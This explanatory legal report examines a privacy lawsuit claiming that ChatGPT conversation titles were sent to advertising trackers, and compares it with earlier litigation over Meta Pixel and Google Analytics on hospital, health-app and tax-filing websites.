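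The share of users who ask about health should grow over a longer period, though OpenAI's report does not show how fast. After four weeks, it would still be 25% if the same quarter of users asked every week, but 68% if each user had an independent one-in-four chance of asking each week. The true figure is presumably in between. Couture's allegations cover more than a year, so it's quite possible that most regular users in her class asked ChatGPT about health at some point.

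| Subject | Share of messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare (OpenAI) | Over 5% | One in four weekly users, or about 200 million |
| Personal finance (OpenAI) | Not given | Over 200 million a month |
| Relationships and personal reflection (Chatterji and colleagues) | 1.9% | Not given |

Couture's lawyers name legal issues alongside finances and health, but the table has no figure for legal questions, and neither of the OpenAI publications the lawyers are said to quote counts them. The best support for the legal part of the claim is anecdotal. *OpenAI Accused of Handing Over Your Intimate Personal Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) draws attention to a similar lawsuit against Perplexity, which ended in a voluntary dismissal. The plaintiff in that case said he had used the service for legal and financial advice without realising that Meta and Google were receiving his information.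 Many people may well ask chatbots about divorces and arrests, but no one has published a count that Couture could cite.

### Mental health

The May complaint does not mention mental health, though it may be the strongest example available. Press accounts of the amended complaint don't mention it either. Journalist Harrison Dupré made the connection the day after Couture sued, writing that millions of people turn to chatbots for emotional support and that many use ChatGPT explicitly as a therapist.

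In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small errors in detection could change the total considerably.

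Using chatbots for mental health advice is much more common than such crises, according to surveys. In early 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. About 13% said they had used generative AI for this purpose, which the researchers estimated to be 5.4 million young people nationally. The survey was not limited to ChatGPT and did not cover older adults.

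These figures would help Couture most with her invasion-of-privacy count, since few people would want an advertising company to receive the topic of someone's conversation about suicide. But her lawyers have not produced a title from any such conversation.

### Private details in ordinary requests

Counting conversations by topic misses the private information that people include while asking for something else. *Trust No Bot* (2024), by Niloofar Mireshghallah, Maria Antoniak and colleagues, looked for personal disclosures in real conversations with OpenAI's models. The conversations came from WildChat, which gave people free access to a chatbot in return for permission to keep and share the logs.

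Information that could identify someone appeared in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the requests to edit code. Most of these requests would not seem sensitive from their topic alone, but a person who wants help translating a letter will usually paste in the whole letter, including names, addresses and whatever else the sender wrote. The researchers also found conversations that described sexual preferences or drug use in detail without containing a name or an address. Software that searches only for identifying information would have missed them.

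WildChat's users knew that researchers would keep their conversations. That may have made them more careful than people who believed they were talking in private, although some may have used the free access to try things they wouldn't do under their own name. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate for ChatGPT as a whole, though they are still good evidence that a harmless-looking task can contain private information.

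OpenAI has had the same difficulty. In its copyright dispute with the *New York Times*, a member of its technical staff described under oath how the company removes identifying information from chats. The procedure removes certain personal identifiers and passwords but is not designed to remove content such as health or financial information, according to MediaPost's *All the private chats fit to sift*. This limit is understandable, because a conversation about an illness would have very little left if all the medical content were removed.

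Private details in ordinary requests help Couture's case by making it more reasonable for users to expect privacy in all their chats, including mundane ones. But they don't help show that chat titles disclose sensitive information, because a title such as "Letter Translation" would not reveal the diagnosis in the letter.

### What users think happens to their chats

An expectation of privacy has to be reasonable to count in law, so it isn't enough for Couture to have believed that nobody else would see her questions. Research on what users generally believe is relevant, but its findings are mixed.

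Zhiping Zhang, Michelle Jia and colleagues examined real ChatGPT conversations and interviewed 19 chatbot users for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024). The users said they weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience. Many misunderstood how the systems handled their data, which made it hard to judge the risk. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common such misunderstandings are.

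Other evidence suggests that Americans are less trusting. *How Americans View Data Privacy*, a survey published by the Pew Research Center in 2023, found that 81% of those who had heard of AI thought companies would use it in ways that made people uncomfortable about their personal information. OpenAI could argue that people who distrust technology companies this much did not expect privacy, but someone who suspects companies of misusing data can still be entitled to object when one does. If widespread distrust were enough to defeat a privacy claim, companies could weaken their customers' rights by misusing data for long enough.

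Two other users have since made allegations similar to Couture's. In a class action proposed in September 2026, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Their lawsuit shows that Couture is not alone in being surprised, but it doesn't establish how common that surprise is among users, and their claims are also untested.

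OpenAI's own statements may be more useful to Couture. When the *New York Times* asked for a large sample of chats in the copyright case, OpenAI objected that it would have to hand over "tens of millions of highly personal conversations", as MediaPost reports. A spokesperson for the newspaper called this fear-mongering and said that no user's privacy was at risk. OpenAI was talking about complete conversations, which reveal far more than titles. Still, after describing its users' chats this way, OpenAI will find it awkward to argue that Couture was unreasonable to think of hers as private.

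### Does a chatbot draw out more than a search box?

People have typed embarrassing questions into Google for decades. If ChatGPT is just another way to search, Couture's sensitivity argument would apply to search engines too, and her lawyers would have a harder time explaining what is special about ChatGPT. Their May complaint adds to the difficulty by describing millions of people using ChatGPT to get answers "in the way people have become accustomed to searching" on Google.

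There are good reasons to think that people disclose more to a chatbot than to a search engine. A search engine mostly needs keywords, and extra details can make the results worse. A chatbot can use those details and ask for more. In its finance announcement, OpenAI encourages users to tell ChatGPT about things like a loan they still owe their parents, and says this broader context is part of what makes the feature useful. OpenAI similarly writes in its health report that answers become more reliable when ChatGPT has details such as insurance documents and clinical instructions. Users who take this advice will disclose more than they would in a search, and they will get better answers for it.

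Experiments with older systems suggest that the social side of conversation also affects what people disclose. In *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), Youngme Moon found that people gave a computer more intimate answers if it first offered some information about itself. For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had an animated character on a screen conduct health-screening interviews. Some participants believed that a person controlled the character, and others believed that it was automated. The second group was less afraid to disclose things and showed sadness more openly.

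Zhang and colleagues similarly found that humanlike interaction with modern chatbots encouraged users to disclose more sensitive information. None of these studies made a direct comparison, which would require testing the same people with the same problem in a chatbot and a search box. It seems very likely that people tell ChatGPT more than they tell Google, but the size of the difference is unknown.

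A larger difference would also help Couture less than it first appears, because the extra details would be in the prompt rather than the title. The title of a long and painful conversation about a divorce might reveal no more than the search "how to file for divorce". The extra details do support her claim about expectations, since people who confide at length usually think they know who is listening.

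### Nobody can sort the chats without reading them

The evidence supports a weaker version of Couture's claim. Many ChatGPT conversations are sensitive, though they are a minority. ChatGPT uses the same page for sensitive and ordinary conversations, and only the user knows in advance which kind a conversation will be.

OpenAI could produce its health figures only by using software to classify what people had written. It could have used similar software to keep sensitive titles away from trackers. Sending trackers a generic title for every chat would have been safer, because the software would sometimes misclassify a title.

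The same problem would arise in court. To decide whose privacy OpenAI had seriously invaded, lawyers or their software would have to find out which class members had revealing titles, which could mean examining millions of titles. This would involve going through the topics of conversations the suit seeks to keep private, and OpenAI could dispute each one. Couture can avoid most of this under section 631 of California's wiretap law, which does not depend on sensitivity.

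## How did the suits over hospital and health websites treat sensitive data?

People sued over tracking code on hospital websites years before anyone sued over ChatGPT. In those cases, judges have mostly agreed that data is sensitive if it shows that an identifiable person is a hospital's patient. They have given less protection to people who were only reading about an illness. Sensitive data alone has not been enough to win the federal wiretap claims, many of which have depended on why the hospital installed the code.

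### What hospitals were sending to Facebook

The best-known evidence comes from *Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites* (2022), by The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies. Its reporters tested the websites of *Newsweek*'s top 100 American hospitals. On 33 of them, the Meta Pixel sent Facebook data whenever a visitor clicked a button to schedule an appointment. The data came with the visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection and can often be linked to a particular household.

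Some of the data was very revealing. University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center's website sent a doctor's name and the search term the reporters had used to find her, "pregnancy termination". Froedtert Hospital's site in Wisconsin sent "Alzheimer's", which the reporters had picked from a menu. Scripps Memorial Hospital's booking form also sent hashed versions of the name, email address and phone number they had typed in.

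The reporters also found the pixel inside the password-protected patient portals of seven health systems. Volunteers with a browser extension recorded what five of the portals sent, including the names of medicines and descriptions of allergic reactions. Piedmont Healthcare's portal in Georgia sent a patient's name, the doctor's name and the time of the appointment. The Markup's follow-up, *This Children's Hospital Network Was Giving Kids' Information to Facebook* (2022), found that the Nemours site sometimes sent the full name of the child who needed the appointment.

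The Markup could not determine what Facebook did with the data. Meta said its filters remove potentially sensitive health data before its advertising systems store it. But New York's financial regulator had reported in 2021 that the filters were "not yet operating with complete accuracy".

Most hospitals did not explain themselves, but a spokesperson for Houston Methodist, whose site had sent the search term "Home abortion", argued that clicking the button "doesn't mean they scheduled" and that people often look for a doctor on behalf of a spouse, friend or parent. The hospital still removed the pixel a few days later. By September, 28 hospitals had removed it or blocked it from sending patient information, according to The Markup's *Meta Faces Mounting Questions from Congress on Health Data Privacy* (2022).

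### How patients turned this into lawsuits

Patients sued under the same kinds of law as Couture because they cannot sue under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which only the government can enforce. HIPAA generally bars hospitals, doctors and insurers from giving identifiable health information to a company like Facebook without the patient's authorisation. The patients used it indirectly, citing it as a reason to expect privacy and citing its violation as the crime in the crime-tort exception.

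Some patients sued their hospital and others sued Meta. The main case against Meta, *In re Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation*, began in the Northern District of California on 17 June 2022, the day after The Markup published its first report. Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says on its case page that at least 664 hospital systems and provider websites sent Meta patient data.

The plaintiffs asked Judge William Orrick for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped Meta from collecting patient data before any trial. He refused in December 2022, but most of the reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2022) favoured the patients.

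Orrick first considered what the pixel sent Meta when a visitor to MedStar Health's website clicked "Log in" on the page leading to its patient portal. It sent the text of the button, the addresses of that page and the next one, and cookies that identified a Facebook user. None of this named an illness, but Orrick concluded that the data together showed that a particular person was a MedStar patient, and that HIPAA protects patient status.

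This distinguished the case from *Smith v. Facebook*, which another judge in the district had dismissed in 2017. A click on a login button got more protection than a visit to the pages in *Smith*, even though those pages covered subjects such as treatment for melanoma, because anyone could read them and nothing in their addresses related to a particular visitor's health.

Orrick also thought that the button and the more detailed page addresses probably counted as contents under the Federal Wiretap Act. One address ended in "ulcerative-colitis", and another included a search for "diabetes". Meta argued that button names and page addresses were not contents, but Orrick said these conveyed the substance of a communication. This reasoning did not depend on HIPAA.

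Meta argued that Facebook users had consented by accepting policies under which it collects data about their activity on other websites, but Orrick considered these policies too general to cover medical information. He quoted a legal textbook example in which someone who agrees to a fist fight has not agreed to be stabbed. Meta's other policies further weakened its defence, because it had told website owners not to send health information and had told users that it required its partners to have the right to share their data.

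Sensitivity mattered most under section 632 of California's wiretap law, which covers only confidential communications. California courts presume that internet communications are not confidential. Orrick departed from that presumption partly because federal law protects communications between patients and their providers, and partly because he considered health "almost uniquely personal", unlike shopping for clothes. He gave similar reasons for thinking the patients had a fairly strong claim for invasion of privacy.

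The patients still lost the motion, because an order forcing Meta to change its systems required both the law and the facts to clearly favour them. The law did not clearly favour them on the federal claim, since other judges in the district had held that a company trying to make money was not trying to commit a tort. The facts were also uncertain. Meta conceded that some health information got past its filters but insisted that no better filters were feasible. The patients' expert, Richard Smith, had seen a Facebook advertisement about ulcerative colitis within two hours of looking up the disease on a hospital's site. Orrick regarded this as anecdotal and wanted evidence from Meta's own records.

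### From the first ruling to four certified classes

Meta then asked the court to dismiss the case, but Orrick let both the federal and California wiretap claims continue (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, 2023).

Orrick did not have to decide whether the crime-tort exception applied. Meta argued that every hospital had consented to the interception by installing the pixel. Orrick replied that installing it did not prove that a hospital had agreed to send sensitive patient data. That depended on what Meta had told the hospital and how the hospital understood it. This reasoning helps patients who sue Meta, but it is of little use against a hospital, because the hospital is a party to its patients' messages regardless of what Meta told it.

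Orrick wanted more detail on the invasion-of-privacy claims, including what kinds of health information the patients had shared. In January 2024 he let the amended claims proceed. According to Cohen Milstein, he rejected at that stage Meta's argument that communications through public web pages could not support the claims.

On 30 October 2026 he certified four classes of Facebook users, covering the period since June 2018. Richards (2026), in *Judge certifies four classes in Meta Pixel health data class action*, describes who belongs to each:

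- **Patient status:** users whose clicks on buttons for portals, appointments, bills or diagnostic services reached Meta.
- **Health information:** users whose messages identifying a doctor, condition or treatment reached Meta.
- **Prescription drugs:** users who communicated with a drug's website and had a prescription for that drug.
- **Device intrusion:** users whose devices received a Meta cookie or ran Meta's code on a provider's site.

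Only the first three classes have wiretap claims. Requiring a prescription largely answers Houston Methodist's objection, because someone who takes a drug is probably reading about it for their own sake.

Certification does not decide whether Meta broke the law. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that Orrick rejected Meta's argument that the differences between users outweighed what they had in common. Meta disputes the allegations and argues that healthcare providers control how they install and configure the pixel, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Accused of Tracking Patients' Medical Appointments, Prescriptions, and Health Conditions* (2026). The case had not settled when Orrick certified the classes.

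Other courts have disagreed about whether such cases suit a class action. In July 2026 a California appeals court found certification warranted in a suit over Adventist Health's use of the Meta Pixel and Google Analytics, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Class certification warranted for hospital's alleged use of tracking-pixel software* (2026). But a federal judge in California refused to certify a class suing Planned Parenthood, despite the sensitive subject. The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' attempt to offer classwide evidence of what the site had sent as "speculation and conjecture", according to Law360's *Class Cert. Denied In Planned Parenthood Tracking Tech Row*.

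### HIPAA and the crime-tort exception

Patients who sue a hospital under the Federal Wiretap Act must overcome the party exception. They usually rely on HIPAA's criminal provision, which punishes people and organisations that knowingly disclose identifiable health information without authorisation. Patients argue that the hospital installed the pixel to send their data to Meta, and that sending it was a crime. If they are right, the hospital intercepted their messages "for the purpose of" committing a crime, and the exception does not apply.

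Judges disagree about whether that conclusion follows. In *Cooper v. Mount Sinai Health System* (2024), a federal judge in New York accepted it at the motion-to-dismiss stage. The judge found that the patients had plausibly alleged that the hospital disclosed their data intentionally, even if for commercial ends, according to BCLP's *Federal Court Rejects Motion to Dismiss Wiretap Claims*. An Illinois judge took a similar view in *Stein v. Edward-Elmhurst Health* in March 2026, reasoning that the exception concerns a criminal act and does not require a criminal motive, according to Fisher Phillips' *Multi-Court Split on Website Tracking Federal Wiretapping Claims Creates Compliance Confusion*.

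Elsewhere, a commercial motive has been enough to defeat the claim. Inside Class Actions' *Court Clarifies Federal Wiretap Act's Crime-Tort Exception* (2025) describes a suit against Cape Cod Healthcare in which the judge accepted that the hospital group had plausibly used trackers for marketing, but not that its "primary motivation" was to commit a crime or tort.

A federal judge in Massachusetts required the same kind of intent in *Progin v. UMass Memorial Health Care* in March 2026, according to Inside Class Actions' *Another Federal Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026). The patients alleged that trackers were on the patient portal as well as the public website. The judge dismissed their claim even though portal data is among the most sensitive kinds of web data.

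Even judges in the same court have reached different results. In 2025, a judge in the Central District of Illinois held in *Doe v. Genesis Health System* that marketing is not a criminal or tortious purpose, according to *The Tracking Pixel Lawsuit Wave Hits Illinois* (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). In March 2026, the same court revived a patient's claim against Sarah D. Culbertson Memorial Hospital because she had plausibly alleged a HIPAA violation, according to *Illinois Health System Is Stuck With Website User Tracking Claim* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

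The stricter reading fits the word "purpose" better, and it stops the exception from applying whenever a disclosure turns out to be unlawful. Its weakness is that companies seldom misuse medical data out of malice. HIPAA sets heavier penalties for people who disclose health information for commercial advantage, so treating a commercial motive as a defence is strange.

Patients may also have to prove that the hospital knew it was disclosing identifiable health information. Houston Methodist, whose site had sent "Home abortion" to Facebook, argued in *Sweat v. Houston Methodist Hospital* (2025) that it had not known. It won without a trial because the patients had no proof that it knew, according to Duane Morris' *Hospital Defeats Wiretap Adtech Class Action* (2025). That defence should be harder to make for a hospital that installs a pixel now, after years of publicity and lawsuits.

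The court in *Stein* acknowledged that judges were "all over the map" and allowed an immediate appeal. The case went to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, urged that court to apply the exception to the hospital. A ruling from that court would not bind courts in California. People suing a company that HIPAA does not cover also need a different crime or tort to use the exception.

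### Patients and people who were only reading

Orrick's conclusion about patient status drew partly on guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA. HHS took the view that a hospital could break HIPAA even on public pages that required no login, by letting a tracker connect a visitor's IP address with a visit to a page about a particular illness or doctor.

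The American Hospital Association sued, and in June 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down that part of the guidance in *American Hospital Association v. Becerra*. Judge Mark Pittman reasoned that HIPAA protects information about a person's own health or care, and that a visit to a public page does not reveal why the person came. A cancer patient and a student writing an essay might read the same page. HHS had tried to make protection depend on the visitor's reasons, which a hospital cannot know. The ruling did not affect the guidance on logged-in pages, and HHS dropped its appeal.

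In October 2024, the highest court in Massachusetts limited such suits on different grounds, holding in *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* that the state's 1968 wiretap law did not clearly cover browsing a website. Kathleen Vita had looked up doctors and medical conditions on two hospitals' websites and sued over alleged tracking. The judges held that the law plainly protected conversations between people, but because it is a criminal law, they resolved the doubt about browsing in the hospitals' favour. They also said the alleged tracking raised serious concerns and might break other laws. Vita's case would have been stronger if she had alleged that someone intercepted her medical records or her messages to a doctor.

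Many cases fall between logging in and idle reading. Fox Rothschild's *Court Allows Sharing of Medical Information Claim to Proceed Under ECPA* (2026) describes a ruling that booking a consultation could count as health information even without a login page. In June 2026, a California federal judge allowed a claim involving a portal login to proceed against the online pharmacy Express Scripts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026).

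The name of a medical condition is strongest as evidence when something else indicates that the visitor is a patient. "Alzheimer's" sent with a click on a booking button suggests that somebody needs treatment, but a visitor may only be curious if the word appears in the address of a public article.

Patients also have to specify what the website sent. Byte Back's *Healthcare Website Tracking Lessons from Four Recent ECPA Rulings* (2025) compares two Illinois decisions. One claim survived where the plaintiff alleged that an urgent care provider had sent Meta and Google her patient status, health conditions and treatment locations. Another court dismissed a claim as too vague. A suit against Highlands Healthcare in Pennsylvania failed for similar reasons, according to Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026).

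### Flo and BetterHelp

Flo is an app in which women record their periods, sex lives and attempts to get pregnant. It is a closer parallel to a chatbot than a hospital is, because HIPAA did not cover it and its users were confiding in a company rather than a doctor. Users sued Flo, Meta, Google and the analytics company Flurry, alleging that code in the app had passed on the information they entered.

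In August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found Meta liable under section 632. The jurors decided that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded users' communications without consent, and that users had reasonably expected that nobody would. Meta had argued that its terms prohibited Flo from sending it sensitive health data. The jury did not set damages.

The verdict shows that users can win under section 632 without a patient relationship or HIPAA, but it doesn't show how much weight the jurors gave to the subject matter, periods and pregnancies. Flo had also promised to keep users' information private, and the jurors may have cared about that just as much.

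The other three companies settled for a total of $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page from Labaton, one of the users' law firms. Google agreed to pay $48 million of it. According to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*, the judge has said he will approve the settlements, but he trimmed the lawyers' request for $19 million in fees, accusing them of "taking money out of consumers' pockets".

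The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar complaint in 2023 against BetterHelp, which sells online therapy. New users had to fill in a mental health questionnaire, and BetterHelp promised to keep their answers private. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp then shared users' email addresses, IP addresses and some of the questionnaire information with Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. An email address alone was sensitive because it showed that its owner had sought therapy. BetterHelp had hashed the email addresses it uploaded, but the FTC alleged that the company knew Facebook could match them to accounts.

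BetterHelp paid $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising. The FTC relied on its general power to stop unfair and deceptive business practices, so it didn't have to prove that anyone had intercepted a message, and BetterHelp's promises were central to the case.

### How much people received

Settlements in these cases can look large until one divides them by the number of people affected.

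| Settlement | Total | People covered | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate Aurora Health, a hospital group in Wisconsin and Illinois | $12.2 million | About 2.5 million | About $5 |
| Novant Health, in North Carolina | $6.6 million | About 1.3 million | About $5 |
| BetterHelp, paid through the FTC | $7.8 million | About 800,000 | Just under $10 |

The hospital averages are only a rough guide. Lawyers' fees come out of the total first, and only people who submit a claim share the rest, so they can receive more than $5 each. Advocate Aurora's settlement capped payments at $50.

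Lost medical privacy is hard to price. Before certifying the classes in the Meta case, Orrick asked the lawyers whether a product with no market could be valued, according to Daily Journal's *Meta class bid turns on value of health data* (2026). California law avoids this problem by setting damages at $5,000 per violation, but settlements there can still be small. Pomona Valley Hospital agreed to pay $600,000, equal to the full statutory damages for 120 violations, to end a suit brought partly under that law, according to *$600K Pomona Valley Hospital Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit*.

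## How did the suits over tax-preparation websites treat financial data?

People who filed their taxes online sued Meta on much the same grounds as the hospital patients. Some of their evidence looked stronger, because tax sites had sent Meta people's incomes and refund amounts. The judge in the main case, P. Casey Pitts of the Northern District of California, let most of the claims go ahead in 2024. But in March 2026 he refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, largely because it would be hard to work out whose tax details Meta had received.

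### What the tax sites sent

The Markup discovered the sharing of tax data through the same volunteer project that had recorded data from hospital portals. After the volunteers' browser extension picked up tax information going to Meta, its reporters opened accounts on the tax sites and reproduced the transmissions in Chrome. *Tax Filing Websites Have Been Sending Users' Financial Information to Facebook* (2022) describes the results.

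| Site | What reached Meta | How |
|---|---|---|
| TaxAct | Filing status, adjusted gross income, refund amount and number of dependants | Extra fields that the pixel does not send by default |
| TaxAct | Hashed names of dependants | An optional feature that scans forms for names and contact details |
| TaxSlayer | Phone numbers and the names of filers and dependants | The same form-scanning feature |
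| H&R Block | Use of health savings accounts, and dependants' college grants and expenses | Page titles, which the pixel collects by default |
| Ramsey SmartTax | Income and refund amount | Text inside a button, which the pixel collects by default when someone clicks it |

TurboTax, the biggest of these services, sent usernames but no financial information.

H&R Block could have sent its data by accident, because the pixel copied page titles that contained the information. Couture alleges that conversation titles left ChatGPT the same way. TaxAct's figures are harder to explain as an accident, because the pixel sends dollar amounts only if the site's operator, or other software on the site, sets it up to. The incomes were also rounded to the nearest thousand dollars and the refunds to the nearest hundred. TaxAct didn't answer the reporters' questions about why.

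Meta said it prohibits websites from sending it financial information and filters out what it can detect. The filter seems to have caught one field from TaxAct, named "student_loan_interest", but it let people's incomes through.

An income figure needs much less interpretation than most of the hospital data, which often left it unclear who was ill. If a tax return gives an income of $52,000, an advertiser can be fairly confident that the filer's household earned about that much. This difference applied mainly to TaxAct and Ramsey, because H&R Block's titles were closer to the hospital evidence. Some hospital data was also specific, since booking forms had sent Meta names that people typed in.

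### The report from Congress

Seven Democratic-aligned members of Congress, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren, published their own investigation on 12 July 2023. They concluded that H&R Block, TaxAct and TaxSlayer had sent Meta information on tens of millions of taxpayers over at least two years, according to Fortune (2023).

The main new finding concerned page titles. An aide to Warren explained that the titles in online tax software can reveal which forms a person has opened, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Tax prep companies shared private taxpayer data with Google and Meta* (2023). Engadget's *Congressional report condemns tax prep companies for sending data to Meta, Google* reports that the pixel recorded whether people had visited pages about dependants, rental income, capital gains and particular tax credits. Opening the rental income page is evidence that someone is a landlord, though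 not proof.

The lawmakers sent their findings to the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the IRS's watchdog. They asked the agencies to investigate and prosecute, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *In New Report, Senators Warren, Wyden, Lawmakers Reveal Massive, Likely Illegal Breach* (2023). One result was a private lawsuit, *Smith v. Google*, which a tax filer brought two days later.

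### Why the claims against Meta survived

H&R Block users had filed the first suit against Meta seven months earlier, on 1 December 2022, according to The Markup's *Meta Sued for Collecting Financial Information Through Tax Filing Websites* (2022). The court combined several suits into *In re Meta Pixel Tax Filing Cases*, in which eight people brought 16 claims. In March 2024, Judge Pitts let ten claims continue at least in part, including those under the Federal Wiretap Act and sections 631 and 632 of California's wiretap law. His order is on FindLaw as *In re: Meta Pixel Tax Filing Cases*.

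Meta argued that it could not have intended to receive tax data because its terms prohibited websites from sending any. Pitts was unconvinced, partly because the only version of those terms Meta had given him dated from 2023, after the litigation began. He also said that having a rule does not prove that anyone meant to follow it, and that Meta and the websites might have ignored it "to their mutual benefit". The plaintiffs called the rule a "sham" and alleged that Meta usually took no action against companies it knew were breaking it. Pitts decided that only evidence could settle what Meta intended.

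Meta's own precautions helped the plaintiffs. Meta argued that Facebook users had consented by accepting policies disclosing that it collects data about their activity on other sites. But it also maintained that it had publicly said it would not collect sensitive financial information, which made it hard to argue that users had agreed to let it do so. On negligence, Pitts reasoned that a company that warns websites about sensitive data and builds filters to catch it can foresee that some websites will send it.

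The tax companies' consent mattered too, because federal wiretap law generally allows an interception if one party to the communication consents. Pitts followed Judge Orrick's reasoning in the hospital litigation and declined to treat installing the pixel as proof that H&R Block and the others had consented. He therefore did not need to consider the crime-tort exception, on which many patients' claims have failed.

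Meta also objected that the plaintiffs had not identified any specific communication that it intercepted. Pitts replied that they did not have to publish their sensitive details to complain that someone had taken them. It was enough to allege that Meta had received what they typed into the tax sites' forms. That part of the ruling may help Couture, who quotes none of her own queries.

The plaintiffs lost some claims for reasons unrelated to how private their data was. For example, Judge Pitts dismissed a claim under Washington state's privacy law because he read the law as protecting communications between individuals, and a tax site's automated system is not an individual. On that reading, the law presumably would not cover conversations with a chatbot either.

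Pitts was more receptive to the argument that personal data has a price. In a September 2023 complaint, the law firm Wisner Baum (2023) claimed that tax return information has "tangible, calculable economic value" and that companies trade it. Pitts accepted that people can suffer an economic loss when a company takes valuable data from them without paying. He thought this could also be true of people who use a free service but would have wanted payment had they known where their information was going.

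### The pen register ruling

In May 2025 the plaintiffs added a claim that the Meta Pixel is a pen register. A pen register on a telephone line records the numbers someone dials but not what they say. California's definition is broader, covering any device or process that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" but not the contents of a communication. Installing or using one requires a court order, with a few exceptions for companies that run communications networks.

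Meta asked Pitts to dismiss the claim, but he refused that August and explained why in *In re Meta Pixel Tax Filing Cases* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

Meta first argued that only the tax sites used the pixel, while Meta used only the data it produced. It compared itself to a prosecutor who relies on phone records that the police have collected. Pitts suggested that Meta was more like a prosecutor who buys the recording device, gets a police officer to install it and then collects the phone numbers in real time.

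Meta's second argument was that the pixel couldn't be a pen register, because the plaintiffs had said for years that it collected the contents of their communications, and the definition of a pen register excludes contents. Pitts found the wording ambiguous, so he looked at the law's purpose, which is to protect Californians' privacy. Under Meta's reading, a company could escape the ban on pen registers by adding a wiretap to the device and collecting even more, and he didn't believe the legislature had wanted that. He added that the claim would survive even under that reading, because the pixel has several functions and the one that records technical data could count as a separate device.

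Under the ruling, people suing over tracking code can argue that a page address or an IP address is addressing information if a judge decides it is not contents. This pen register claim doesn't depend on how sensitive the page is. But Pitts did not decide whether the pixel's data fits the definition, because Meta had not challenged that point. Suits over the pixel typically include a wiretap claim, a pen register claim or both, according to Klein Moynihan Turco's *Meta Pixel Case Survives Motion To Dismiss* (2025). Couture's May complaint has no pen register claim.

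### Why the class failed

The plaintiffs first proposed a class of people whose tax filing information Meta obtained. They later asked Pitts to certify a broader class of everyone who had visited the tax sites and whose "data" appeared in Meta's database, according to *Court Denies Class Certification in Meta Pixel Case* (Trevino, 2026). Pitts denied certification on 30 March 2026.

Meta's lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2026) say that the plaintiffs widened the class because the evidence showed that Meta had received no tax filing information about any of them. This is one side's account, but part of the ruling is consistent with it. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Class-Treatment Bid in Tax-Data Collection Suit* (2026) reports that none of the named plaintiffs had standing over data from TaxAct. Standing, the right to bring a claim, depends on having been harmed. The plaintiffs therefore could not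 use the case's best evidence, the incomes and refunds that TaxAct had sent to Meta.

That left H&R Block, where widening the class created a deadline problem. People have one year to sue under California's wiretap law, a limit that could also affect Couture's older chats. Filing a class action pauses this limit for everyone in the proposed class, but not for people the lawyers add years later, as Cardinal (2026) explains in *Court Denies Class Certification In Internet Tracking Case*. The court would have had to work out who belonged to the original class, which might have meant going through terabytes of data line by line. Pitts concluded that these individual questions would overwhelm the common ones.

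Pitts also distinguished between sensitive data and data in general. In one example the plaintiffs gave, someone visited an H&R Block article about whether you can claim a boyfriend on your taxes, and the page's address, which ended in "claiming-boyfriend-on-taxes", went to Meta. They alleged that Meta had received thousands of similar addresses, about subjects such as loans and lotteries. But websites also have many pages that reveal little about a visitor, and Pitts was not persuaded that page addresses "necessarily" disclose tax information. An IP address or a visit to a generic page might not be enough to show that a person was harmed.

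Trevino and Cardinal both write for law firms that advise companies facing such suits, so they unsurprisingly regard the decision as a useful precedent. It was a serious defeat for the plaintiffs, but it left open whether Meta broke the law, and the eight people who sued could still pursue their own claims. No later ruling in the case appears to have been reported.

Seven months later, Orrick certified classes in the hospital litigation. Most were limited to people whose revealing clicks or messages had reached Meta, which avoided some of the problems Pitts saw in a class based on any data at all. The tax plaintiffs might have done better with a narrower class, but if Meta's lawyers are right about the evidence, none of the eight would have belonged to it.

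### The suits against Google and H&R Block

*Smith v. Google*, the suit that followed the congressional report, is also before Pitts and concerns Google Analytics on the same three tax sites. According to Levine's *Google Tax-Filing Pixel Class Action* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that TaxAct and TaxSlayer told Senate investigators that income and refund amounts had gone to Google. Google denies wrongdoing and says its policies prohibit customers from sending it sensitive or identifying data.

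Pitts refused to dismiss the case in June 2024. He again declined to assume that the tax companies had consented just by installing the code. He also found it plausible that filers reasonably expected their tax information to stay private. As of July 2026, the court had scheduled a jury trial for 2 November. It is unclear whether the trial went ahead.

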